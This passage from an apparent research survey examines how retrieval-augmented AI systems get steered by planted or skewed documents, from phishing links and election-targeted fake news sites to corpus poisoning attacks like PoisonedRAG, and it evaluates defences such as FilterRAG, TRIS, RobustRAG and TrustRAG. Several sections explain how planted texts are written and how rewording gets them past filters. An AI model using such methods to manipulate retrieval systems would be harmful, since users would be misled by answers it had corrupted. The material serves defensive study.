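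Antipov (2026) reports in *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* that the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the login pages of banks and large retailers. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of 2,905 answers, or about 50. Copilot's first link in one answer was a fake Wells Fargo login page, and another answer described a counterfeit Kohl's shop as official. These links led to working sites that attackers controlled, whereas the problem in Netcraft's 2025 test was mainly invented or abandoned web addresses.

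Antipov attributes the problem to GEO, but the figures can't show that, because a phishing page written for email victims or ordinary search could also end up in an AI answer. A company called Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a shop, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Scam sites displaced smaller brands most often, probably because there are fewer genuine pages about those brands. Like Antipov's figures, these results show AI tools citing bad sources, but not that anyone created those sources to influence AI.

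### Fake local news before an election

The design of a group of websites found in October 2026 is stronger evidence of intent. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes research by VisionHeight, an Israeli security company, on fake local news sites with names such as "Wolverine State Report". The company first found 37 sites in six US states and later counted at least 14 states and 460 pages. The sites repeat, hundreds of times, that a named candidate is the stronger choice for voters who care about housing, taxes or some other issue. Few people would read such pages, but the pages closely match the questions a voter might ask a chatbot. The sites also cite one another and specifically allow the crawlers of major US AI companies, which many real news sites block.

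VisionHeight didn't identify who was responsible. It also confirmed little about the effect on answers, beyond finding that Perplexity gave one of the pages, from a site called Tarheel State Report, as its first source. Local races are still a promising target, because there may be few other pages comparing two candidates for a minor office.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots in favour of a state. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, studied the sites' content and technical features over several months. Its February 2024 report, *Portal Kombat*, identified at least 193 related sites. They published almost nothing original and mainly reposted material from Russian news agencies and pro-Russian social media accounts. This is good evidence of coordinated propaganda, but VIGINUM did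 not investigate chatbots.

The suspicion that chatbots were the target became prominent a year later. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network was publishing more than three million articles a year on sites that were awkward to use and attracted few readers. It suggested that the articles might be meant for the crawlers that collect text for AI companies rather than for people, and called this practice "LLM grooming".

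NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, phrasing each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers. They linked to false stories on Pravda sites in 56 answers, or 12%.

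Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far less repetition of false claims in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal on misinformation. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok and collected 416 answers. Only 5% repeated a false claim. About 8% referred to a Pravda site, and most of those cast doubt on the claim. The references appeared mostly in answers about obscure claims that established news outlets had barely covered, such as alleged NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns. The researchers attributed these results to a shortage of good sources, often called a data void, rather than to successful grooming.

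The two studies found fairly similar rates of reference to Pravda sites, 12% and 8%. They differ widely on how often chatbots repeated false claims, but NewsGuard's 33% includes every repeated claim, whether or not it came from a Pravda site. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malicious, which probably raised the rate. In a 2025 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in roughly a tenth of their answers to neutral questions and a quarter of their answers to malicious ones. The lower of the two studies' repetition rates is probably the better guide to what an ordinary user would see, although 13 questions are too few to be sure.

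A page that fills a data void may still have been planted. The concepts that Liu and colleagues invented were data voids too, and the researchers filled them on purpose. A shortage of good sources explains why a page gets retrieved, but not why somebody published it. A network that reposts millions of articles will fill some voids by accident, but an operator who knew about them could target them. VIGINUM's evidence shows that the network exists to spread propaganda. The claim that it was built for chatbots relies mainly on its volume and its lack of readers, which might also result if the operator were paid by the article.

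### Live search or training data?

Most of the field evidence concerns live search, although the word "grooming" suggests that the articles enter a model's training data. Liu and colleagues saw their markers in answers within days, and in one case within an hour, which is much too fast for training a new model. Doubao kept citing deleted articles, probably because a search index still held an old copy. Johnson writes of content designed to "train" chatbots to favour candidates, but describes a chatbot searching the web for an answer.

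It is harder to tell whether the Pravda results came from live search or from training. An answer that links to a Pravda article probably drew on live search, while one that repeats the claim without a link could have come from training. Even then, the model may have learned the claim from the original source, since the network copies most of its material. To test for grooming, researchers could choose a claim that appeared only on Pravda sites and, with web search switched off, ask about it in models trained before and after the sites published it.

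## How does bias enter a retrieval system when nobody plants it?

Gaps in a corpus can mislead a retrieval system even if nobody tries to exploit them, and so can a corpus written mostly by one side. The retriever and the language model then add their own biases, which can strengthen or weaken the original slant. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) measured gender bias at each stage with questions that asked for someone whose work in a given occupation had an impact. Each question offered a man and a woman who both qualified, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy. The corpus was Wikipedia introductions to historical figures. The table gives the share of men at each stage, converted from the paper's bias scores.

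| Stage | Men |
|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 75% |
| Top document from the retriever | 90% |
| Answers from Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval | 54% |
| Answers with one retrieved document | 90% |
| Answers with five retrieved documents | 83% |

The corpus had three times as many documents about men as about women, and the retriever made the imbalance larger, picking men nine times out of ten. Llama picked men and women almost equally often without retrieval, but when given one retrieved biography, it picked men at the same rate as the retriever. It was following an instruction in the prompt to choose based on the context.

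### What the corpus contains

Salari and colleagues studied the corpus in more detail in their COVID-19 experiment. The articles promoting unapproved treatments came from sources such as the medical journal Cureus, campaigning sites and Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers. The other articles came from LitCovid, a US government database of COVID-19 research.

To find the discourses in this material, Salari and colleagues first compared the vocabulary of the two groups and found 1,345 keywords typical of the orthodox articles and 553 typical of the rest. They then looked for words that often appeared within four words of a keyword and kept the 500 strongest pairs from each group. They sorted these pairs into five dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds variables that rise and fall together. Each dimension has two ends, and an article with many word pairs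 from one end usually has few from the other. An expert interpreted the patterns and labelled the ends.

The two ends of a dimension can be different topics rather than opposing opinions. One dimension has articles promoting hydroxychloroquine at one end and articles about the pandemic's effect on mental health at the other. The researchers used the three clearest dimensions and the five most typical articles at each end, so the models drew on 30 articles rather than all 1,117.

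Salari and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Qwen2.5 model two questions on each of 18 topics, with and without passages from these articles. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the answers and the articles twice, using embeddings to compare meaning and weighted word counts to compare wording. The table gives the averages for the four models, first without retrieval and then with it.

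| Discourse in the articles | Meaning | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed drugs are effective | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.72 |
| Comparisons of treatments favour disputed drugs | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Statistics show that disputed drugs reduce deaths | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.76 → 0.82 |
| The pandemic affects mental health | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.66 → 0.74 |
| Research should follow ethical standards | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
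| Scientists should share and discuss data | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.83 → 0.84 |

Retrieval made the answers more similar to all three discourses that favour disputed drugs. But the largest increase was for mental health, which isn't a side in the dispute, so some of the increase probably comes from models reusing the vocabulary of whatever they are given. Similarity is also a poor measure of agreement. Gemini's answers had a similarity of 0.81 to the articles promoting disputed drugs before it received any of them, yet Gemini rejects hydroxychloroquine in the paper's sample answer. A count of how many answers recommended the drug would have been much more informative.

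The paper's account of its significance tests is inconsistent. According to the text, retrieval under the ordinary prompt significantly changed the wording of answers but not their meaning. In the table, the change in meaning is marked as significant and the change in wording is not, even though the p-value for wording is 0.043, below the stated threshold of 0.05. Going by the p-values, both changes were significant, though the change in wording was only barely so.

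Salari and colleagues also tried an "enhanced" prompt, which told the models to answer according to a particular ideology and described that ideology and its typical vocabulary. This is deliberate steering by whoever writes the prompt, not inherited bias. It also differs from corpus poisoning, because someone who plants a document doesn't normally control the prompt. The instruction worked even without retrieval. Gemini's sample answer, for example, now described hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin, an antibiotic, as a potentially effective treatment. When the models had the articles, the average similarity in meaning was almost the same under both prompts.

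### What the retriever favours

A retriever can return slanted results from a corpus that looks balanced. In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) searched 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half of them of women, for role models and influential people in various fields. Women received 12.5% of the exposure, which measures appearances in the top five results and gives more weight to higher ranks. They also made up 13% of the people cited in GPT-4o-mini's answers. The study was small, with one embedding model and four question templates, and Tikoo cut each biography to its first 100 words, so a different set-up might produce a much smaller gap.

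Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, looked for a general rule connecting the retriever's bias to the bias of the answers. They scored both from −1 to 1. On political questions, −1 means that every document or answer is liberal and 1 means that every one is conservative. On questions about public figures, −1 means all men and 1 means all women. The researchers then trained many versions of one embedding model to favour different sides, and gave the top document from each version to six language models. The results fitted a straight line,

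R = s · E + L + ε

where R is the bias of the answers, E is the bias of the retrieved documents and L is the model's bias without retrieval. The sensitivity s is the slope of the line, and ε covers other influences, such as documents that don't answer the question. If s is 0.5, raising E by 0.4 raises R by 0.2.

All six models were highly sensitive to the documents when naming public figures. They were less sensitive on political questions, and their sensitivity varied more. Mistral 7B leaned much further left than the Gemma models but responded more to the documents, so a strong bias didn't necessarily make a model resistant. E reflects the corpus as well as the embedding model, because a retriever can return only what the corpus contains.

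Retrievers can also favour a style of writing. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with versions that a language model had rewritten without changing the meaning. The five retrievers that had been trained extensively on questions with marked relevant passages, such as those in MS MARCO, favoured the machine-written versions on every dataset. The other eight had mixed preferences. The effect was moderate. On the five datasets that the paper covers in most detail, machine-written passages took about 55 to 58% of the top five places on average, again with higher places weighted more.

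Training seems to cause this preference for machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested Contriever on a collection of scientific claims before and after training it on MS MARCO. Before training, Contriever ranked a relevant human-written passage first for 27.7% of claims and a relevant machine-written one first for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of shift in all three retrievers they trained themselves.

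It is less clear what the retrievers learn to look for. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable, and Huang and colleagues found that the passages marked relevant in MS MARCO are also more predictable than the rest of the collection. A retriever could therefore learn to treat predictability as a sign of relevance. But the correlation between a passage's unpredictability and the retrievers' scores was tiny, between −0.02 and −0.03. When Xion and Nejdl measured predictability using the trained retrievers' representations of the text, it matched relevance little better than chance. Predictability is at most one of several features involved.

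Favouring machine-written text doesn't slant the answers in these tests, because both versions of a passage have the same meaning. It would slant them on a subject where one side uses language models more than the other, such as when sellers of a supplement generate hundreds of articles and its critics write a few by hand. It could also help an attacker who uses a language model to write the planted text, as PoisonedRAG did.

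Huang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the preference. One was to change the training, so that the retriever learned to tell a relevant passage only from passages that were relevant to other questions. This cut the average preference by about three-quarters compared with standard training, but the retriever also became less accurate. The other works on a finished retriever. The researchers averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine-written and human-written versions to get a direction n of length 1, then removed that direction from each passage's embedding v:

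v′ = v − (v · n) n

For example, if n is (0, 1), the embedding (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 0). On the five datasets, this removed about 90% of the preference in one retriever and between a third and a half in the other four.

### Documents the retriever misses

A document can be in the corpus and still hardly ever reach the model. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) call this a blind spot in *With Argus Eyes*. They tested retrievers on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, using one subject as the query for another linked to it in the Wikidata database. A query about Romanesque architecture should retrieve the paragraph about a church built in that style. The retriever had to rank each target in the top 50 of 800 articles. With Contriever, the average target reached the top 50 about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

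Each query was an encyclopedia paragraph about a related subject, not a question about the target, so the 11% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary searches succeed. The more useful finding is that the misses were systematic. A simple statistical model could estimate from a subject's embedding how often the retriever would find it, and its estimates correlated with the results at 0.64 to 0.78 for the eight retrievers tested. Developers could therefore look for subjects a retriever is likely to miss before any user asks about them.

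Taghavi and colleagues didn't test whether blind spots favour one side of an argument. Blind spots could easily do so in a small corpus. Suppose the clinic that collected early hydroxychloroquine studies later adds the report of a large trial, but the report refers to the drug only by an abbreviation. If the retriever misses the report, the assistant will keep citing the early studies.

The researchers' remedy, ARGUS, identifies names that the retriever is likely to miss and adds copies of the document that include background on those names from Wikipedia. Across the eight retrievers, it raised the average ranking score by 3.4, 6.8 and 1.7 points out of 100 on three benchmarks. For one of the retrievers, it flagged 95% of the names in a benchmark. At two extra copies per name, that would nearly triple the index. In a version that adds no copies, a language model writes the background into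 the document, and the result replaces the original. This version also improved retrieval, but the system then searches the rewritten text instead of the author's.

### How the model weighs what it reads

Balanced documents don't guarantee balanced answers. For their political test, Zhao and colleagues built a corpus with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements and asked the models to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer to each question. Without retrieval, Llama chose the liberal answer 86% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 90% of the time. With one retrieved document, these figures fell to 65% and 66%. Retrieval reduced the slant, but both models still leaned further left than the top results, 56% of which were liberal.

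Some of the other results are misleading because the bias score counts a refusal as neutral. With one retrieved document, the liberal share of the questions Mistral answered fell from about 83% to 66%. Its score still moved left, from −0.225 to −0.32, because it had refused 65.5% of the questions without retrieval. Adding documents also made models take a side more often. Gemma 2 9B refused 89% of the questions without retrieval and 15.5% with it.

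When the system retrieves several documents, their order matters. Zhao and colleagues extended the straight-line formula by giving each position p its own weight:

R = Σₚ wₚ Eₚ + L + ε

On political questions, Llama and Gemma gave the most weight to the first documents, while Qwen weighted the documents more evenly. The formula predicted the political results well, but it explained only about 40% of the variation in Gemma's answers about men and women when it received five documents. The researchers suggest that refusals were part of the reason.

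Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieval can weaken stereotypes. They gave Llama 3 8B sentences with a missing word and compared the probability of a stereotyped word with that of an alternative:

bias = max(0, log P(stereotype) − log P(alternative))

The model answered without retrieval, with Wikipedia passages, and with passages from a sample of the web. In a separate test, the researchers told it to reason step by step before answering. The table gives the average bias, and lower is better.

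| | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

Retrieval reduced bias in direct answers by about 15% and also reduced it in two tests of longer responses. Parihar and Cheng think varied passages dilute the model's stereotypes. This explanation fits the small difference between Wikipedia and the web, but it can't be true of every collection, because Zhao and colleagues' biographies made Llama's answers much more male. Those biographies were directly relevant to the choice between a man and a woman, while Parihar and Cheng's passages came from general collections and often had little to do with the sentence.

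The effect also depended on the model. With Mistral 7B, retrieval slightly increased the average bias on the missing-word test, from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with the web. For stereotypes about disability, it rose from 1.64 to 2.22 with Wikipedia and 2.37 with the web.

Reasoning on its own made little difference to Llama, but reasoning about retrieved passages raised the bias well above its original level. Parihar and Cheng suggest that the model justifies its choice with stereotyped associations. Another explanation is possible because the formula counts every preference for the alternative word as zero. If the log-probability differences for two sentences are 1 and −1, the average bias is 0.5. If reasoning makes the model more certain of both choices and the differences become 4 and −4, the average rises to 2, although the model is no more inclined towards stereotypes overall.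 The researchers ran each test once, on small models from 2023 and 2024, so the result is a reason to test newer reasoning models but not good evidence about them.

### Balancing the corpus

The obvious remedy for a one-sided corpus is to add what is missing or remove some of the excess. When Kim and colleagues varied the proportions of two opposing groups in a small corpus, the bias of the answers changed with them. *CatRAG* (2026) describes a corpus written to counter bias. It contains short general statements, for example that many nurses are men, which the system retrieves when a question might invite a stereotype. Adding text to shift the answers is the same operation as corpus poisoning, except that the people who run the system do it openly.

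Kim and colleagues warn that removing documents also removes knowledge. Equal numbers can also be the wrong target. Zhao and colleagues aimed for equal shares only because both answers to each of their questions were acceptable, and they say the target doesn't apply to questions in general. A medical assistant with equal numbers of articles for and against hydroxychloroquine would be badly misleading. The political test also showed that answers can be unbalanced even when the corpus is exactly balanced.

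### Adjusting the embedder

Kim and colleagues' formula implies that a neutral retriever is often not enough. If the model leans one way, the documents have to lean the other way to cancel it out. Ignoring ε, the answers are neutral when

E = −L / s

To become neutral, a model with a bias of −0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.5 needs documents with a bias of 0.4, which means that 70% of them favour the other side. If the sensitivity is only 0.1, the documents would need a bias of 2. Their bias can't exceed 1, so no choice of documents would make that model neutral. Kim and colleagues found a model for which this approach couldn't work.

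They trained the embedding model to place questions closer to documents about women or with conservative views, and further from documents about men or with liberal views. To preserve the model's general ability, they either changed only its last few layers or averaged the new parameters with the old ones. This cancelled the bias of all six main models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is several thousand times larger than the embedding model.

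The models needed very different amounts of correction. Llama 405B needed documents with a bias of just 0.04 to give neutral political answers, while Mistral needed 0.53, or about three conservative documents for every liberal one. A developer who replaced Mistral with Llama and kept the same embedding model would push the answers to the right. The adjusted embedding model still worked after small changes to the corpus.

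Correcting for gender bias barely changed retrieval quality. After the political correction, the score for the top result on a general benchmark fell from 0.526 to between 0.481 and 0.513 for five of the six models, a loss of up to 9%. The researchers call the loss minimal, which understates the effect of the political correction. They corrected one bias at a time, and it isn't known whether a single embedding model could correct several.

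### Fair ranking

A developer can instead leave the embedding model alone and change which of its results reach the language model. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, describe four companies whose pages are equally relevant to a question about running shoes. If the system always takes the same top two, the other companies never appear in an answer. They therefore sampled rankings at random, favoring documents with higher scores, so that equally good documents would get similar exposure over many requests. Across twelve RAG systems and seven tasks, fairer rankings tended to lower quality, usually only slightly, and some systems did better than with a fixed ranking.

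This method is fair only if the retriever's scores are fair. When Tikoo tried it on the biographies, women's exposure was 9.4%, no better than the 12.5% under the ordinary ranking, because the retriever had already given women lower scores. Requiring roughly equal numbers of men and women in the top five raised women's exposure only to 29%, because the women mostly took the lower places. A third method tracked exposure while it built the list and corrected any imbalance, which brought women to 52%. But GPT-4o-mini then correctly cited only 61% of the people in its answers from the retrieved articles, down from 87%, and women made up 63% of those cited.

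Zhao and colleagues aimed at the bias of the answers instead of the exposure of the documents. Their algorithm, FARO, uses the position weights to predict how a set of documents will affect the answers. It adjusts the relevance of each document at each position to

relevance − (μ / |Q|) · wₚ · a

where |Q| is the number of questions and a is 1 or −1, depending on the document's side. The value of μ determines which side gets a bonus and how large it is. FARO finds the best arrangement for each of 81 values of μ, then keeps the most relevant one with a predicted bias between −0.1 and 0.1.

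The answers actually fell within that range in 17 of 24 tests, which covered four models, two kinds of bias and three values of k. With two documents, Llama's bias on questions about men and women went from −0.80 to 0.02. Relevance stayed between 0.81 and 1, where 1 is the most relevant set among 20 candidates and 0 is the least relevant. It generally fell more on questions about men and women, because the corpus had fewer suitable documents about women. On political questions, FARO had no effect on Gemma, apparently because it predicted that Gemma's answers would already be close enough to neutral.

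FARO needs a label for which side each document belongs to, which is easy to supply for biographies of men and women but much harder for an ordinary web page about taxes or vaccines. It also assumes that those labels and the relevance scores are reliable, and nobody tried to manipulate either in these experiments.

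## How well do filters and voting stop planted documents?

Most defences against planted documents work after retrieval and before the model answers. A planted text is already among the top-k results, and the system tries to remove it, limit its effect on the model or outvote it. In published tests, several defences cut attack success rates from above 60% to below 15%. But most of those tests use texts made by PoisonedRAG, which have features an attacker could easily drop, such as opening with the user's exact question.

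### Filtering by wording

One of the three simple defences Zou and colleagues tried against PoisonedRAG was to delete duplicate texts, but a language model writes each of the attack's five texts separately, so they seldom match word for word. Another was to reword the user's question before searching, so that it no longer matched the copy in the planted text. That helped only a little, because a reworded question has nearly the same embedding as the original.

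They also tried removing texts with high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds a text. That should work on gibberish like Zhong and colleagues' passages. But Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIS* that text written by a language model is often more fluent than genuine web pages, so a strict filter would delete the genuine pages first. An attacker can also check perplexity in advance. Thornton required each document in the attack to score below 100 on GPT-2, an early language model. That is not far above the 50 to 80 typical of technical documentation.

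Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, look for a different feature. A passage written to match one question and state one answer packs words related to both into a small space. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved text alone, then calculates

density = Σ freq(w) / U

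The sum covers every word w in the text that is close in meaning to a word in the question or in the small model's answer. freq(w) is the number of times w appears, and U is the number of different words in the text. FilterRAG discards texts with a density of 0.2 or more. Suppose a planted text has 25 different words, and words related to the question or answer appear eight times. Its density is 0.32, so the filter removes it. If an encyclopedia passage has 70 different words and such words appear seven times, its density is 0.10 and the filter keeps it.

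With GPT-3.5 writing the answers, FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 94% to 8% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 9% on MS-MARCO and from 88% to 3% on Natural Questions. Those rates are close to the 8%, 6% and 1% at which the model gave the attacker's answer with nothing planted. Accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than in a clean system.

The experiment favored the filter because every question came with two planted and two genuine texts, and the system needed only two for its answer. A perfect filter could therefore always fill the context with genuine texts. The filter may also remove genuine pages, such as a company's FAQ page, which would probably have a high density because it repeats a question and answers it briefly. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, halving the threshold to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 84% to 62%, because the filter removed too many genuine texts.

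A second version, ML-FilterRAG, feeds the density, perplexity and two other measures to a trained classifier. It recovered some of the lost accuracy, but Edemacu and colleagues trained the classifier on texts that GPT-4o had written to imitate the planted texts in the test. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker with a different style.

TRIS, a defence by Bin Munir and colleagues, applies three checks to the 50 texts it retrieves for each question. A cluster check uses a second model to convert the texts into embeddings, sorts them into groups and keeps the largest group. A copying check compares the first 20 tokens of each text with the question and discards close matches. A memory check prompts a language model to answer from memory, then drops texts that strongly contradict its answer, unless they give evidence of a legitimate update.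 TRIS keeps a text when the model is unsure about it.

With the cluster and copying checks, TRIS reduced the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The table gives the success rate on Natural Questions with different combinations.

| Checks in use | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 74% |
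| Clusters | 33% | 57% |
| Copying | 4% | 71% |
| Memory | 68% | 71% |
| Clusters and copying | 3% | 53% |
| Clusters and memory | 11% | 28% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

Almost all of the success against the black-box attack came from the copying check, which detects planted text that copies the question. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the copied question, this check removed almost nothing, and the retriever still placed nearly all five planted texts in its top 50. The attack then succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions targets and 44% of HotpotQA targets despite the cluster and copying checks. Adding the memory check reduced the Natural Questions figure to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

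TRIS also needs a long list of texts. When it retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85 to 93% of the time, more often than it did with no defence when 50 were retrieved. Bin Munir and colleagues say this is because so few texts are hard to cluster. Another likely reason is that planted texts made up most of the five, and so formed the largest cluster. Many RAG systems pass only three to five texts to the model, but they could retrieve 50 and filter them first.

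### Activations and attention

A defender who runs the language model can also inspect its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) records the activations for the last token before the model begins its answer. It trains a small neural network to place activations from correct answers close together and far from those of answers produced by planted texts. To classify a new answer, the detector finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

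Across three datasets and five language models, the detector caught 97 to 99.9% of the manipulated answers. It wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 7% of correct ones, usually about 1 or 2%. It did about as well when one of the five texts was planted as when all five were.

Even a 1% false alarm rate would be a problem where attacks are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is manipulated, and the detector catches 98% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 answers, it would catch 98 of the 100 manipulated ones and flag 999 unmanipulated ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. Tan and colleagues also trained the detector on correct answers from accurate texts and wrong answers from planted texts, so it may have learned to recognise wrong answers, or conflict with the model's memory, rather than planting. An accidental error in the corpus might therefore trigger it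 too.

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) proposes SDAG, a method that blocks attention between retrieved documents. A language model normally uses attention to draw on all earlier tokens when it builds its representation of each token, so a planted document can affect how the model represents a genuine document that comes after it. With SDAG, tokens in a document can draw only on the instructions and on earlier tokens in the same document, while the question and the answer can still draw on everything. The method requires no retraining.

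The table shows attack success rates against Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 questions from each dataset, first with ordinary attention and then with SDAG.

| Planted documents | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 68% → 41% | 47% → 20% | 41% → 17% |
| 2 of 5 | 77% → 63% | 62% → 46% | 52% → 39% |
| 3 of 10 | 82% → 67% | 66% → 49% | 55% → 43% |

SDAG helps most against a single planted document, where filters that look for groups of similar texts tend to fail. RAGDefender, one such filter, left the attack success rate on HotpotQA at 70% when one of five documents was planted, but cut it to 32% when two were. Adding SDAG lowered the 32% to 28%.

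A lower attack success rate didn't always mean better answers. With one planted document among five Natural Questions texts, SDAG cut the success rate by 24 percentage points but raised accuracy only from 33% to 37%, as the model often gave another wrong answer. SDAG also reduced accuracy when nobody had planted anything, although a short round of fine-tuning reversed the loss.

### Answering from each document separately

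*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which separates documents more strictly. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, which can be as small as one passage, has the model answer the question from each group alone, and then combines the answers.

In a simplified example, a system retrieves five documents on whether hydroxychloroquine reduces deaths from COVID-19. Four lead the model to answer "no" and one, an early study that turned out to be wrong, leads it to answer "yes", so "no" wins 4 to 1. If an attacker's document replaces one of the four, "no" still wins 3 to 2. If the attacker replaces two, "yes" wins 3 to 2 and the system gives the wrong answer.

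More generally, if *a* documents support the right answer and *b* support the wrong one, the right answer survives *m* replacements in the worst case when

a − m > b + m, or m < (a − b) / 2

Here m < 1.5, so the system can withstand one planted document. With a unanimous 5 to 0 vote, it could withstand two. The early study therefore makes the attack easier, even though it was not part of it.

Real answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the most common keywords, without the passages. Another version combines the next-word probabilities that the model predicts from each group of passages. Each probability is between 0 and 1, which limits how much any one group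 can change the total.

These limits allow Xiang and colleagues to prove a guarantee for individual questions. Let M(r, a) score a response r against the correct answer a. The defence is robust at level τ if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ

for every response r′ that could result when an attacker inserts up to k′ passages. The passages can contain anything and appear anywhere in the list, and the attacker may know the question, the corpus, the model and the defence. For a factual question scored 1 or 0, a τ of 1 means that no such attack can make the answer wrong.

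Xiang and colleagues mainly studied one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and the researchers proved that 38% would stay correct under any attack within that limit. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no guarantee. The other 33% that RobustRAG got right aren't necessarily easy to attack, because the proof covers the worst case. In tests with PoisonedRAG and injected instructions, RobustRAG reduced attack success from over 90% to about 10%.

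The guarantee holds only if useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, but for most of the questions that Zhang and colleagues checked, the top five retrieved texts included at most two relevant ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that a web attacker is unlikely to control many of the top results, because the search engine ranks them. Their argument is reasonable for popular questions but less reasonable for narrow ones, such as the road-bike ranking that Tang and colleagues requested from Wenxin.

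The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the genuine documents. If four out of five genuine articles repeat a common error, that error will win the vote.

Answering from each document separately should weaken CorruptRAG, because the model then reads each genuine source without seeing the claim that the source is outdated. But it also makes questions that need facts from several documents hard to answer. In the *TrustRAG* tests (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the keyword version of RobustRAG answered 54% of HotpotQA questions correctly with nothing planted, compared with 78% for ordinary RAG using the same model. One planted document still succeeded on 27% of the questions, down from 68%.

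### Clustering and conflict resolution

Zhou and colleagues' own defence, also called TrustRAG, uses the fact that planted texts for one question tend to resemble one another, since they come from the same model, state the same answer and have the same question attached. TrustRAG sorts the retrieved texts into two clusters by their embeddings and looks for a tight cluster that may be planted. It also measures how much wording the texts share. The texts in a cluster with one planted text and several genuine ones will share little wording, so TrustRAG keeps the cluster and leaves the planted text to the next stage.

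In that stage, called conflict resolution, the model first writes what it can about the question without any documents. It then compares that text with the remaining texts, groups those that agree, discards those that seem malicious or irrelevant, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

With Mistral Nemo 12B and one planted document, TrustRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 68% to 13% on HotpotQA, from 51% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 43% to 12% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy across the three datasets rose from 28–52% to 67–84%. Clustering alone did little in this test, as expected with only one planted document, so most of the improvement came from conflict resolution.

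Conflict resolution depends on the model knowing something about the answer, which it often does in these datasets. Mistral Nemo answered 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly without any documents and 69% with ordinary retrieval. A model that knows the answer can reject a false document, but it knows much less about a company's refund policy or an event from last week. Xiang and colleagues assume that the model's own knowledge is missing or unreliable, since otherwise there would be little reason to retrieve anything. This assumption fits most uses of RAG better, but it makes defense harder.

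Memory checks can at least avoid removing genuine texts when the model has no information about the subject. Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after their model's training data ended. The memory check in TRIS made no decision on any of them and removed none of the 50 genuine texts. Facts that have changed since training are harder to handle, because the model still gives the old version with confidence. TRIS makes an exception for texts with evidence of an update, but CorruptRAG's planted texts are designed to look like updates.

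The clustering stage could also remove legitimate text. When many newspapers print the same agency report, their articles have nearly identical embeddings and share most of their wording, as planted copies would.

### When attack success rate misleads

The studies so far mostly measure attack success by searching each answer for the attacker's chosen words. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show how much this can distort the results. They took 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and generated four answers to each question, with and without planted texts and with and without a defence. They kept the question, target answer and model (Llama 3 8B) the same across all four, so they could see which answers the defence had changed.

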